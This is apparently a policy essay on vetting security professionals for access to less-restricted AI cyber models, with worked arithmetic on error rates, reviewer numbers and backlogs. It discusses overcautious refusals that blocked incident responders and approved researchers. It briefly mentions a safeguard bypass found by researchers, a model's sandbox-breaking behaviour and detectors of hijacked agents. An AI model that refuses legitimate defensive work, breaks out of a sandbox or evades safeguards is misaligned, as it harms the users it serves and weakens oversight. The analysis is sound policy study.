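A case from July 2026 gives better evidence about honest users. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated the break-in by AI agents. Its staff tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The staff ran GLM 5.2 on their own machines instead and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company, so some defenders may prefer open models even if vetting improves.

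Hugging Face is a well-known company with an obvious reason to study an attack on itself. Filters blocked it because they could not recognize an incident responder, and better vetting could fix that. The company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, argued in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the blocks. Her claim was a little too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic already ran vetting programs, but a company under attack can't wait days for approval.

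The case says little about attackers' use of open models, because the agents that broke in were OpenAI's own.

#### What a lead of a few months is worth

Vetting could give defenders a head start even if open models catch up within months. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that managed access can "buy defenders time to prepare". Defenders would get a new head start with each new model, for as long as the leading developers stayed ahead.

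A permanent lead of several months is valuable for defenders if the damage depends on the gap between their tools and attackers' tools. If attackers only need a tool that is good enough, the lead stops mattering once an open model reaches that level. Rescorla believes that open models have already reached it for many harmful tasks. The value of a lead probably also differs by target. It may help a browser maker that can patch within days, but not a water company that runs software nobody has updated in ten years.

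Defenders must also use the time well. On the Broadband Breakfast panel, Amy Robertson of the defense contractor MITRE said a 30-day government review of new models might be enough to find some of the worst problems, but not to prepare defenders to deal with them. Vaibhav Garg, who directs security research at the internet provider Comcast, added that many organizations lack the capacity to check findings, rank them and install fixes. The researchers who coined the term "differential access" similarly argued in Lawfare that widening the gap between attackers and defenders requires getting tools to defenders as well as limiting who may have them.

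The part of the argument that holds up best concerns honest individuals who are refused access. A refused attacker and a refused freelancer may both turn to an open model, but only refusing the freelancer hurts security. Whether vetting is worth that harm depends on how much more capable the restricted model is than open ones, which changes with every release.

### Companies lack the records, powers and reach

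Suppose a security tester in Jakarta applies with a genuine passport and a small company's registration papers. To find out whether the tester has a fraud conviction or works for an intelligence service, a reviewer would need court records, police files or secret intelligence. An AI company has no right to see most of these and cannot make anyone answer its questions. Its users also live under many legal systems. It will therefore judge applicants badly, and those far from its home country worst.

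This argument about developers' competence is largely a reconstruction, although OpenAI has asked for help with a related problem. TechInformed reported that OpenAI wants the government to share threat intelligence faster and to set up a hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others can exchange warnings.

Published critics more often question whether companies should make these decisions at all. Garg told the panel that access affects the public interest, so private companies should not decide it alone. He wanted a "public and transparent and well-coordinated process", comparable to the industry's 1990s rules for reporting software flaws. The other panelists broadly agreed that the companies' internal deliberations were not enough. By then, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. RUSI accepted that there are reasonable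 arguments for tiers, but asked who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse applicants have if they are refused.

Companies have since addressed some of these objections. Anthropic now publishes detailed criteria for testing firms and consults the US government on its highest tier. Companies can also buy identity checks from specialists. They have made less progress on appeals, since OpenAI's support staff cannot explain or override a refusal.

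A contributor to War on the Rocks wants the US administration to decide who gets full-strength tools. A government has police records and legal powers, but it may be less willing than a company to approve foreigners. The June order on Anthropic's models excluded all foreigners. The legal scholar Peter Swire pointed out in Scientific American that American security depends on partners abroad, because an intruder can break into a weaker foreign company and move on from there. In the same article, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, feared that such restrictions would put people off US companies and help Chinese ones. RUSI expected the restrictions to push other countries toward open-weight models.

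The argument therefore makes a good case for outside help, published rules and independent appeals. It does not show that vetting is impossible, because a company need not do all of it alone. The argument is strongest when applied to individuals and small firms abroad, because the company knows least about them and its home government may not want to help.

### What OpenAI's remark concedes

In April, OpenAI, which runs one of the two main vetting programs, argued for vetting users by objective criteria instead of manual decisions. The same announcement said that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which can look like an admission that vetting cannot work.

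Two days later, OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should be broad but "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reported that OpenAI also opposed restricting such models to a limited group of approved partners. So "centrally decide" seems to mean hand-picking users, as Anthropic had first done with Project Glasswing that month. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer a method that admits more customers.

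Whether vetting is "practical" is a separate question from whether it is "appropriate". Automation can reduce the workload, but it leaves mostly unanswered whether a company has the right to choose who gets protection. OpenAI still writes the criteria, sets the pass mark and decides what happens to people who fail, so a freelancer has no more say when software rejects them than when an employee does.

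The remark is still an admission that staff cannot judge everyone case by case. This matters because the automated part of OpenAI's process is much better at establishing who someone is than what they intend. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI still asks for further evidence about each organization and does not accept applications from individuals. Judging by its practice, the company has not yet found objective criteria it trusts for the riskiest access, and it lacks them mostly for people with the least documentation.

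## The case that the failures can be fixed

Perhaps OpenAI lacks objective criteria for its riskiest access only because its program is young. In December 2026 the program was ten months old, and Anthropic's three tiers were two months old. Both companies had already fixed some early faults and expect to fix more.

Most of the published case for this view comes from the two companies, which gain customers if it is right. It has some outside support from the think tank IAPS, which favors managed access, and from Linder and colleagues, who suggest tiers based on verification. That support is for controlling access, however, and does not settle whether a developer can check hundreds of thousands of people.

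Whether AI developers can vet security users at large scale depends on how many people need a check, how much of the checking can be left to software and employers, and how accurate it has to be. Banks, app stores and the companies that issue website certificates already check very large populations, so they offer some guidance.

### Better filters, fewer applicants

When OpenAI launched its program, it wrote, "Our goal is for very few users to need to join." At the time, a false alarm could move a programmer's account to a weaker model until the programmer verified their identity. OpenAI planned to switch, in most cases, to judging individual requests. A programmer would then lose only one answer to a false alarm and would have little reason to join.

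Developers can also relax their filters as other models become more capable. Anthropic designed Fable 5's filters to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Once other models can find them, blocking Fable 5 from doing so no longer protects anyone. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that found it just before then would have given attackers something new, but today every scanner detects it. A given task should therefore need special access only temporarily.

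Many defenders also want a result and don't need to talk to the model. In August Anthropic argued that the riskiest behavior occurs when users can prompt a model directly, and that the risk is much lower when they receive only a patch or an alert. Its scanning product, Claude Security, runs a Mythos model over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 this way without joining the CVP. That may be all a generalist needs to make software safer. Some risk remains, because a thief who managed to load stolen code into the scanner would get a list of its weaknesses.

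#### What has happened to the filters

Anthropic's filters raised more false alarms before they improved. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions.

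Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an August update had cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. In September, Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer security interruptions per session. In early tests in November, Anthropic recorded about 60 percent fewer security blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it described the safeguards as equally robust.

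Two cuts of 60 percent would leave 16 percent of the original blocks, but the September figure applied only to some users, so the actual combined reduction is uncertain. Blocks can fall because a filter makes fewer mistakes or because it lets more harmful requests through, and the evidence for fewer mistakes comes from Anthropic.

Even if wrongful blocks did fall by 60 percent, the number of applicants would fall by less. Suppose each security request has a 5 percent chance of a wrongful block, and one block is enough to make someone apply. If a user makes *n* requests a month, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table shows the effect of cutting the chance per request to 2 percent.

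| Requests per month | Chance of a block at 5% per request | Chance of a block at 2% per request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 64% |

The occasional user's chance of being blocked falls by more than half, but the frequent user's falls by less than a third. These numbers are invented, and real blocks cluster around particular kinds of work. Still, better filters should remove programmers and generalists from the queue much sooner than they remove security specialists.

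They do even less for professional testers, whom the filters block on purpose. Pogorelec noted that Fable's classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit generation. More capable models can also lead developers to make filters stricter. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at security work. Its filters made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Earlier in the year, while expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic called it "a major challenge" to make safeguards both strong and precise enough.

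OpenAI's record fits its original goal less well, since Blue approval makes no difference on its newest models. OpenAI now lets users switch Daybreak on for a single request, but it must still approve their account or organization first. There is little sign that "very few" users now need the program, though this doesn't prove that the goal has failed, because stronger models can do more of the work for which people seek access.

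The argument therefore holds for part of the population. Better filters and finished products could plausibly serve ordinary programmers and most generalists, which would cut the number of people to vet from over a million to a few hundred thousand. AI developers would still need to vet the people who attack systems for a living and some of the specialists in fields such as incident response.

### Automatic checks for most of the rest

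Developers can spend less on each applicant if most applicants need only limited access. In April OpenAI wanted systems that could validate "trustworthy users and use cases" more automatically and objectively. A month later it expected the access level that became Blue to handle "the vast majority of legitimate defensive workflows", with people needing the more permissive model only if their authorized work still met refusals. If OpenAI is right, software can check most applicants' passports, and staff can study a much smaller number of testing firms.

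Approval for the lower tier can be fast. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, published one researcher's account of being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved for the CVP that afternoon. One case is weak evidence of the average wait, and the program had only one level of access at the time.

Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are slower and running late. People who think the failures can be fixed would expect delays two months after a launch, and would tell Anthropic to hire more reviewers. Clearer evidence from applicants could also save reviewers time. Anthropic asks applicants to link to public registries and certification directories so it can check their claims independently. Software could do some of this checking, since looking up a certificate number doesn't require judging the applicant's character.

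A light check is adequate only if the access it grants is of limited value, and Blue users can already use GPT-5.6 Sol for serious exploit development. If OpenAI reserves the reduced refusals on every new generation for Red, as it has on its newest models, a larger share of applicants will need human review.

The tiers save work only if older capabilities move down to the lower tier as fast as new ones enter at the top. OpenAI expects access to broaden as it becomes more confident about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether their owners have agreed. Identity checks help with the first of these, but even better checks would not settle the other two, which concern authorization.

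### Employers who answer for their staff

An AI developer can check a bank and let the bank choose which of its security testers get access. The bank's head of security has interviewed the testers, called their references and watched them work, and the developer could not practically learn as much about each of them. In April, OpenAI named the first organizations in its program, including easily identified companies such as JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Cisco and Cloudflare.

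If 10,000 organizations had an average of 50 approved users each, a developer could cover half a million people with 10,000 reviews. Approved organizations can also add staff without a new application, up to the limit for their tier. A developer can reuse what it already knows about an organization. For example, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), existing members of that project move into the Specialized Access tier.

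One company can count as several organizations. Anthropic requires a separate application for each of a company's Claude organizations, including separate ones for its Claude and Claude Console accounts, so a large company may have to apply several times.

Anthropic's Team plans have the opposite problem. Anthropic advises organizations that can assign access by role to give none to people who do no security work. But on a Team plan, approval for Defense Access covers every user, and the administrator cannot limit it to the security staff, so a firm's bookkeeper gets the same reduced safeguards as its incident responder. Better execution could fix this failure, because Anthropic could add a setting that lets Team administrators choose who gets access.

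A setting would not help freelancers, who have no employer to vouch for them, or cases where the employer is careless or fraudulent. Employers can greatly reduce the number of reviews, but the people they leave out are mostly the ones developers already find hardest to judge.

### Raising the cost of an attack

A check can let some attackers through and still discourage most of them. Suppose each fraudulent application costs an attacker $2,000 in forged papers and company fees, and one in ten succeeds. An attacker would then spend $20,000 on average to get in. In general, the expected cost is *C* / *a*, where *C* is the cost of each attempt and *a* is the chance that it succeeds. A developer can raise this cost by catching more fraudulent applications or by making each attempt more expensive.

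An attacker should pay for fraudulent access only if the restricted model is worth enough more to them than the best open-weight one to justify the price. They also have to consider the risk that the developer will notice the misuse, close the account and give the police evidence to trace them. On this argument, vetting only needs to make fraud a bad investment for most criminals. The argument is weaker for state-backed groups, which may have large budgets and no fear of arrest.

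Supporters also point out that vetting is one safeguard among several. OpenAI lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved use and legal attestations among its controls for Daybreak. Anthropic calls its combination of model training, classifiers and later analysis of misuse "defense in depth". If three safeguards each missed one misuse in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one misuse in a thousand would get past all three.

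The weakness of this argument is that approval switches off some of those safeguards. Blue users bypass the filters, and Red users also bypass most of the model's refusals. If monitoring is the only one of the three safeguards left, one misuse in ten gets through instead of one in a thousand. The real numbers are unknown, and neither tier removes every other control. But the other safeguards cannot justify a weak identity check if passing that check is the reason for removing them.

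The argument is stronger for Blue than for Red, since Blue users still face a model that refuses to attack live targets. It is also stronger for crimes that take time. A developer may catch someone who spends weeks using the model to break into one company after another, but it can do much less about a user who gets one working exploit, copies it and never signs in again.

### What banks, app stores and certificate issuers do

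Large banks check millions of customers, mostly with software. A program compares an applicant's details with identity documents, credit records and lists of people under sanctions, and staff look at the cases it flags. Banks also grade customers by risk. Someone who wants an account for their salary gets a basic check, while a company with hidden owners gets a much closer one. Banks continue to monitor customers after the account opens. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers follow the same pattern.

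Banks' customer checks also show that a check can be useful without being reliable. Criminals still move money through banks, sometimes on a large scale. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included conspiracy to commit money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The usual conclusion was that TD Bank had checked its customers badly, not that banks cannot check customers.

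However, the law requires banks to identify their customers, and regulators can punish banks that don't. AI developers have set up their programs largely by choice. A customer who refuses to answer one bank's questions will face much the same questions at the next, but someone who fails an AI developer's checks can download an open-weight model without answering any.

Banks can also use records that others keep. Credit agencies know how applicants have handled debts, and in some countries banks may legally warn one another about suspected money laundering. Security has public records of good work, such as the CVE catalog, but AI developers have few ways to find out whom other developers have expelled. This difference may be temporary, since the companies could build a system for sharing that information. But a mistaken expulsion at one company could then shut an honest researcher out of all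 of them.

Finally, banks can measure much of their risk in money. If a thief steals $500 from an account, the bank can refund it and compare its yearly losses with the cost of stricter checks. But a refund can't undo the harm from an attack that closes a hospital. Money laundering resembles that kind of harm more closely, because the victims of the drug trade or human trafficking are not the bank's customers, and the bank doesn't count their suffering among its losses. Nobody knows how much laundering the checks prevent, either. So banks are a weaker precedent for preventing rare and severe harm than for limiting ordinary fraud.

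Banks also show how vetting can lead to false rejections. They have dropped charities and money-transfer firms because checking them costs more than their business is worth. An AI developer has the same incentive to neglect a freelancer on a cheap plan.

App stores have an advantage that AI developers lack. Besides verifying publishers, Apple and Google inspect each app, and the phone limits what it can do. If a harmful app gets through, they can remove it from the store and often disable copies on people's phones. An AI developer cannot recall an exploit after a user has saved it.

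Certificate issuers provide the most useful lesson, because the largest of them check only whether an applicant controls a web address. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the address's real owner. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, issues certificates automatically for hundreds of millions of sites. The applicant proves control by placing a code on the site or in the address's public records. Let's Encrypt does not check whether the applicant is honest, so fraudulent sites get certificates too.

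An AI developer could use the same method to check authorization. Before a model attacked a website, the user would have to place a code on the site, which an outsider normally couldn't do without the owner's help. Anthropic already requires something similar of customers who apply through a cloud provider, who must run a command to prove that they administer the cloud account. The method would suit tests of live websites, but it would not help when someone asks for an exploit for software on their own computer and then uses it elsewhere. An intruder who already controlled a server could also place the code.

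### What would prove this view wrong

Developers have already addressed several failures through ordinary work. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing them after approval, and three months later OpenAI released a model that refused far less. Anthropic replaced one broad approval with three tiers. Other failures are administrative, such as when OpenAI had to ask some Daybreak members to verify themselves again after an issue changed their access.

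But supporters of this view can excuse any failure by asking for more staff, better tools or clearer rules. The view is worth testing only if they accept that some failures would count against it even after the developers had made those improvements.

The best test would measure both how often reviewers accept attackers and how often they refuse legitimate applicants. A developer could send its reviewers a mix of applications from people it knows to be legitimate and from testers imitating attackers, without saying which is which, and repeat the exercise after a year of improvements. If reviewers then made fewer errors of both kinds, better execution would have helped. If they could reduce one error only by increasing the other, the evidence would be too weak to tell the two groups apart, and hiring more reviewers would not help.

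Waiting times would be another test. Delays for Red Team Access in the first months fit either view. Delays would do more to weaken the case that the failures can be fixed if they continued after Anthropic had added reviewers and the initial rush had passed, especially if each new model brought another wave of applicants.

The claim about filters would be wrong if wrongful blocks kept falling but the number of people who needed approval did not. That would mean the remaining applicants wanted the capabilities that developers restrict on purpose.

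These tests need enough time. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Three weeks after the launch, it had a classifier that stopped one more bypass but interrupted more honest programmers. By November the blocks had fallen sharply, so concluding in July that the extra staff had only exchanged one error for another would have been premature. Engineers can retrain such filters on many examples of good and bad requests. A developer that vets people has far fewer known cases to learn from, because an attacker who passes the checks and is never caught looks the same in its records as an honest user.

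## How errors, workload and waiting times grow with the number of applicants

A developer could face a million applications if most security generalists applied along with the specialists. OpenAI planned in April for only thousands of individuals, so this section has to estimate the effects of a million applications by arithmetic rather than from experience. It assumes that 0.1 percent of the applicants, or 1,000 people, are malicious, and that the developer's check stops 95 percent of them and wrongly refuses 2 percent of everyone else. Any later input without a named source is also an assumption.

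The check would refuse 950 malicious applicants and approve the other 50. It would also refuse 19,980 honest ones.

### Why most refusals would be wrong

Only 950 of the 20,930 refusals would be correct, which is 4.5 percent. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, explains why. The chance that a refused applicant is malicious is:

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

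The top of the fraction is the share of applicants who are malicious and fail the check. The bottom is that share plus the share who are honest and fail it. The check is 47.5 times as likely to refuse an attacker as an honest person, but honest people outnumber attackers 999 to 1. The developer therefore refuses 21 honest people for every attacker it refuses.

The check still does a lot of good. One approved person in about 19,600 would be malicious, compared with one applicant in 1,000.

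Meehl and Rosen described this problem for psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). The US National Research Council used the same proportions to judge polygraph screening of government staff in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. Even if the test were more accurate than the council expected any polygraph to be in practice, 95 to 99.5 percent of the employees who failed it would be innocent.

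The council rated tests on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. According to the National Academies' appendix *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, a test that scores 0.90 and catches 80 percent of spies would wrongly accuse 208 people for each spy it caught. The check imagined here does ten times better by that measure and would score about 0.996 on the council's statistical model, so the assumptions favor vetting. A check that scored 0.90 would have to refuse 43 percent of honest applicants to stop 95 percent of malicious ones. If it refused only 2 percent of honest applicants, it would approve about 600 of the 1,000 malicious ones.

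The two views of vetting differ on whether the checks can keep getting more accurate. As the council pointed out, at any given accuracy a screener can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, while a more accurate test reduces both.

### What changes the number of errors

All the rows below are for a million applicants.

| Assumption changed | Malicious applicants approved | Honest applicants refused | Refusals that are correct |
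|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 applicants is malicious | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 1 in 10,000 applicants is malicious | 5 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Check stops 80% of malicious applicants | 200 | 19,980 | 3.8% |
| Check refuses 0.2% of honest applicants | 50 | 1,998 | 32% |
| Check stops 99% of malicious applicants but refuses 10% of honest ones | 10 | 99,900 | 1.0% |

The share of attackers among the applicants, which statisticians call the base rate, makes a large difference, but the developer doesn't know what it is. The council wrote that nobody ever knows the actual base rate in screening. The developer can't learn much about it from the number of refusals. If one applicant in 10,000 were malicious instead of one in 1,000, total refusals would fall only from 20,930 to 20,093. The developer would miss that difference if its estimate of how often it refuses honest people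 were wrong by a tenth of a percentage point.

Cutting wrongful refusals to 0.2 percent would help honest applicants greatly, but experience with other detectors suggests this is hard. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that systems for detecting computer break-ins need a very low rate of false alarms. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 percent, with rare exceptions near 0.1 percent. A developer could instead refuse only applicants who show several warning signs at once. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models such systems. In the model, false alarms fall very quickly as the system requires more signs, but beyond a certain point it also misses more real targets.

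An average error rate can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Suppose a tenth of honest applicants have thin records, as students and newcomers often do. If the check refuses 11 percent of them and 1 percent of the others, the average is still 2 percent, but the applicants with thin records receive 55 percent of the wrongful refusals. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless runs, but 39 percent of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. Although it scored 0.879 on the scale that the council used, only about one alert in 250 would be correct if one run in 1,000 were an attack.

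The number of applicants does not change these percentages. With 100,000 applicants, the original check would approve 5 attackers and refuse 1,998 honest people. With 5,000 applicants, only 5 would be attackers, and there is a 77 percent chance that the check would stop them all. A small program could therefore let in no attackers using a check that would let in dozens at full size.

A developer could easily misread the results of a blind trial with mock attackers. If 500 of 1,000 test applications came from mock attackers, the same check would correctly refuse 475 applications and wrongly refuse 10, so 98 percent of its refusals would be correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that such figures mislead when attacks are more common in the test data than in real life.

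### Second checks and repeated applications

A developer can reduce wrongful refusals by checking refused applicants again. About one in 22 of them is malicious, a much higher share than among all applicants. If the second check has the same error rates but uses different evidence, so that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it would clear all but 400 of the honest people, and 69 percent of the remaining refusals would be correct. But it would also approve about 48 more attackers, nearly doubling the number approved to 98.

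If the second check used the same evidence, many honest people would fail again. A user described a similar problem on OpenAI's community forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The user had passed an identity check by the verification company Persona, but retried four or five times and got the same refusal. The user blamed a bug, and a single complaint doesn't show how common the problem is.

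Allowing people to reapply also gives attackers more chances. Suppose an attacker applies under a different name or company each time and the developer does not connect the attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of getting in at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. Of the 1,000 attackers, 226 would get in within five attempts, 401 within ten and 642 within twenty. A check that stops 95 percent of malicious applications would stop only 60 percent of the attackers who apply ten times.

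With Anthropic's seven-day wait between applications, ten attempts in a row would take at least nine weeks, but someone with several false identities could apply under all of them at once. In August, OpenAI did not allow retries or appeals, but by late November it offered some applicants another attempt. A ban on retries makes wrongful refusals permanent. Developers can avoid that by allowing retries. They can also link each retry to the person's earlier attempts, because an applicant who has already failed under two other names deserves a much closer look. Linking attempts works only if the identity check can recognize the same person under different names.

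### How many reviewers

About 156 full-time reviewers could handle a million applications in a year under the following assumptions. If software settles 90 percent of them and staff spend 30 minutes on each of the rest, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 31 reviewers at 1,600 hours a year. An offensive tier with 50,000 close reviews of four hours each would add 200,000 hours, or 125 reviewers. If each reviewer cost $150,000 a year, all 156 would cost about $23 million, or $23 per applicant. A four-hour second check of everyone refused would require 52 more reviewers.

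Approved users also create work. The US government now monitors people who hold security clearances instead of reinvestigating them every few years, and some of the monitoring alerts need a follow-up investigation. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that pending follow-ups rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. If 1 percent of the 979,070 people approved in the example caused an alert each year, and each alert took two hours to resolve, the developer would need another 12 reviewers.

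### How backlogs form and clear

Staffing for an average day leaves a developer short when a new model or tier comes out. Suppose that 3,000 applications arrive each day for ten days and the staff can decide 1,000 a day. At the end of the rush, 20,000 applications will be waiting. If arrivals then fall to 800 a day, the backlog shrinks by only 200 a day and takes 100 days to clear. In general, a backlog of *B* takes *B* / (*c* − *a*) days to clear, where *c* is the number of decisions per day and *a* is the number of arrivals. A little spare capacity therefore makes a big difference:

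| Decisions per day | Backlog after the rush | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 21,000 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 1,200 | 18,000 | 45 |
| 1,500 | 15,000 | 21 |

At 1,000 decisions a day, someone who applied at the end of the rush would wait about 20 days, and someone who applied 50 days later would still wait 10 days.

Incomplete applications can prevent a backlog from clearing. If a quarter of the 800 daily applicants had to resubmit, the staff would have 1,000 applications to decide each day and no time for the backlog. Anthropic tells people whose reviews are late that they don't need to reapply, which should avoid some duplicates. In US government vetting, files that investigators send back take an average of 12.5 days to fix, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

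Another rush may arrive before staff have cleared the last one. OpenAI introduced new cyber models in April, May, August and November 2026. If a rush like the one above came every 90 days, each would add 20,000 applications, and staff would clear only 16,000 in the 80 days between rushes. The backlog would grow by 4,000 with every new model.

The main US agency that investigates clearance applicants cut its backlog from about 259,000 cases in mid-2024 to about 101,000 in early 2026. Within months it rose again to more than 152,000, partly because of the monitoring alerts and partly because agencies sent more requests. However, about 80 percent of applicants start work after a preliminary check, without waiting for the full process. Similarly, Anthropic gives some applicants a lower tier while it reviews the rest.

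Published waiting times can also leave out the people who wait longest. The Performance Accountability Council used to count only the fastest 90 percent of investigations. In the spring of 2026, investigations for high-risk jobs averaged 67 days by that method and 82 days when the council counted all of them.

### When wider access is worth the harm

Whether these errors are acceptable depends on what the access is worth. Let *H* be the number of honest people approved and *V* the average defensive value that each gains from it. Let *M* be the number of malicious people approved, *D* the average extra damage that each does because of it, and *K* the cost of vetting. Lifting restrictions for a tier is worthwhile when:

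*H* × *V* > *M* × *D* + *K*

In the original example, *H* is 979,020 and *M* is 50. If *V* is $100 a year and *K* is the $23 million for reviewers, vetted access is better than no access when each misuser does less than about $1.5 million of extra damage a year. It is better than opening the tier to everyone when each misuser does more than about $27,000. Below $27,000, the damage that vetting prevents is less than the reviewers' pay plus the value lost by refusing honest people.

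*D* is an average, and one severe attack can account for most of it. If 49 of the 50 misusers caused no damage and the other caused $1 billion, the average would be $20 million and the developer should have kept the tier closed.

Since *H* and *M* grow in proportion to the number of applicants, size alone does not make a program worse. A program may get worse as it grows if later applicants have less use for the access, as generalists do compared with professional testers. A fixed limit on total damage would also limit the program's size. Developers should apply the condition to each tier separately, because *V* and *D* depend on the task. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests research into finer tiers based on how likely malicious use is and how much harm it would do.

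#### How open-weight models change the answer

Open-weight models lower *V* as well as *D*, because honest users have an alternative too. Suppose an open model cut both by 90 percent. Honest users in the example would then gain only $9.8 million from vetted access, less than half of what the reviewers cost, so vetting would not be worthwhile no matter how accurate it was. If the open model were just as good for every purpose, *V* and *D* would both be zero and the restrictions would protect nobody.

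But attackers and defenders may not find substitutes equally quickly. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for decisions about releasing open-weight models, and the same reasoning applies to vetting. The capability that access adds for a group after *t* years is:

*q* × *e*^(−λ*t*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and λ is the rate at which its members find substitutes. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43. After one year, 61 percent of the attackers would have one, but only 50 percent of the defenders. At that point, restrictions would hold back defenders more than these attackers.

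Commey does not conclude that developers should drop restrictions. Open access would give opportunistic attackers almost the full benefit of such a capability, because they have few other ways to get it. If a state adversary already has an adequate substitute, restrictions make sense only when the harm they prevent from other attackers outweighs what defenders lose.

Tests in mid-2026 suggest that open models were only a partial substitute for closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open models with earlier closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The open models lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Running the better open model, GLM-5.2, through a long simulated attack cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for similar closed models. In July, AISI and its US counterpart,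 CAISI, tested Kimi K3, and *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest closed models. This lag supports the staged approach of admitting a few users first and more later.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the "marginal risk" of successive open releases, meaning the danger each adds to what existing technology allows, can compound into a substantial increase even if each addition is acceptable on its own. The same could happen with vetting if each developer relaxed its restrictions because a rival's model was nearly as capable.

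### What more money could fix

Developers can pay for enough reviewers, spare capacity for a launch and second checks for refused applicants. In these examples, that would cost at most tens of millions of dollars a year. Long delays would therefore result more from a developer's priorities than from the size of the task.

More money is less effective at stopping the few attackers who pass vetting. Extra reviewers help only if they have evidence that attackers find hard to fake, since ten people who read the same forged reference are likely to make the same mistake.

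A developer also cannot easily pay to find out how many attackers it has approved. Investigating 10,000 randomly chosen approved users for 40 hours each would cost about $37 million. If 50 of the 979,070 approved users were malicious, there would be a 60 percent chance that the sample contained none of them. Even if the sample contained one, the investigators would have to recognize someone who had already fooled the original check.

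## How well identity checks work on large populations

The error rates in the worked examples were assumptions, but real measurements exist for identity checks. Governments and banks have run these checks on many millions of people, and laboratories have tested the products they use. An identity check covers only the first question about an applicant, which is who the person is. The answers to the other questions depend on it, because a reference or a published vulnerability is useful evidence only if it belongs to the person applying.

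### The steps of a remote check

US federal agencies follow a standard called SP 800-63-4, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the standard's volume on identity checks, set out three things to establish. The claimed identity must belong to one real person, the documents must be genuine and accurate, and the applicant must be their rightful owner. On a phone, this usually takes five steps:

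1. **Document capture.** The applicant photographs a passport or driver's license, and software reads the details. This produces an image but doesn't prove that the document is real.
2. **Authenticity tests.** Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the printed text with the machine-readable code. It can't feel raised lettering or examine the card under ultraviolet light, as a trained inspector could.
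3. **Selfie match.** Software compares the applicant's face with the photo on the document. A match links the face to the document, whether or not the document is genuine.
4. **Liveness test.** Software looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera, sometimes by asking them to turn their head or smile. It doesn't establish who that person is.
5. **Database lookup.** The checker compares the details with records held by a government agency or another reliable source. This can confirm that the person exists, but not that the applicant is that person.

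Each kind of deception has to get past only some of these steps:

| What the applicant presents | Steps that can catch it |
|---|---|
| Someone else's genuine document | Selfie match |
| A forged document with their own photo and invented details | Authenticity tests, database lookup |
| A forged document with their own photo and a real person's details | Authenticity tests, and the lookup if the records include a photo |
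| A computer-generated face in place of their own | Liveness test |
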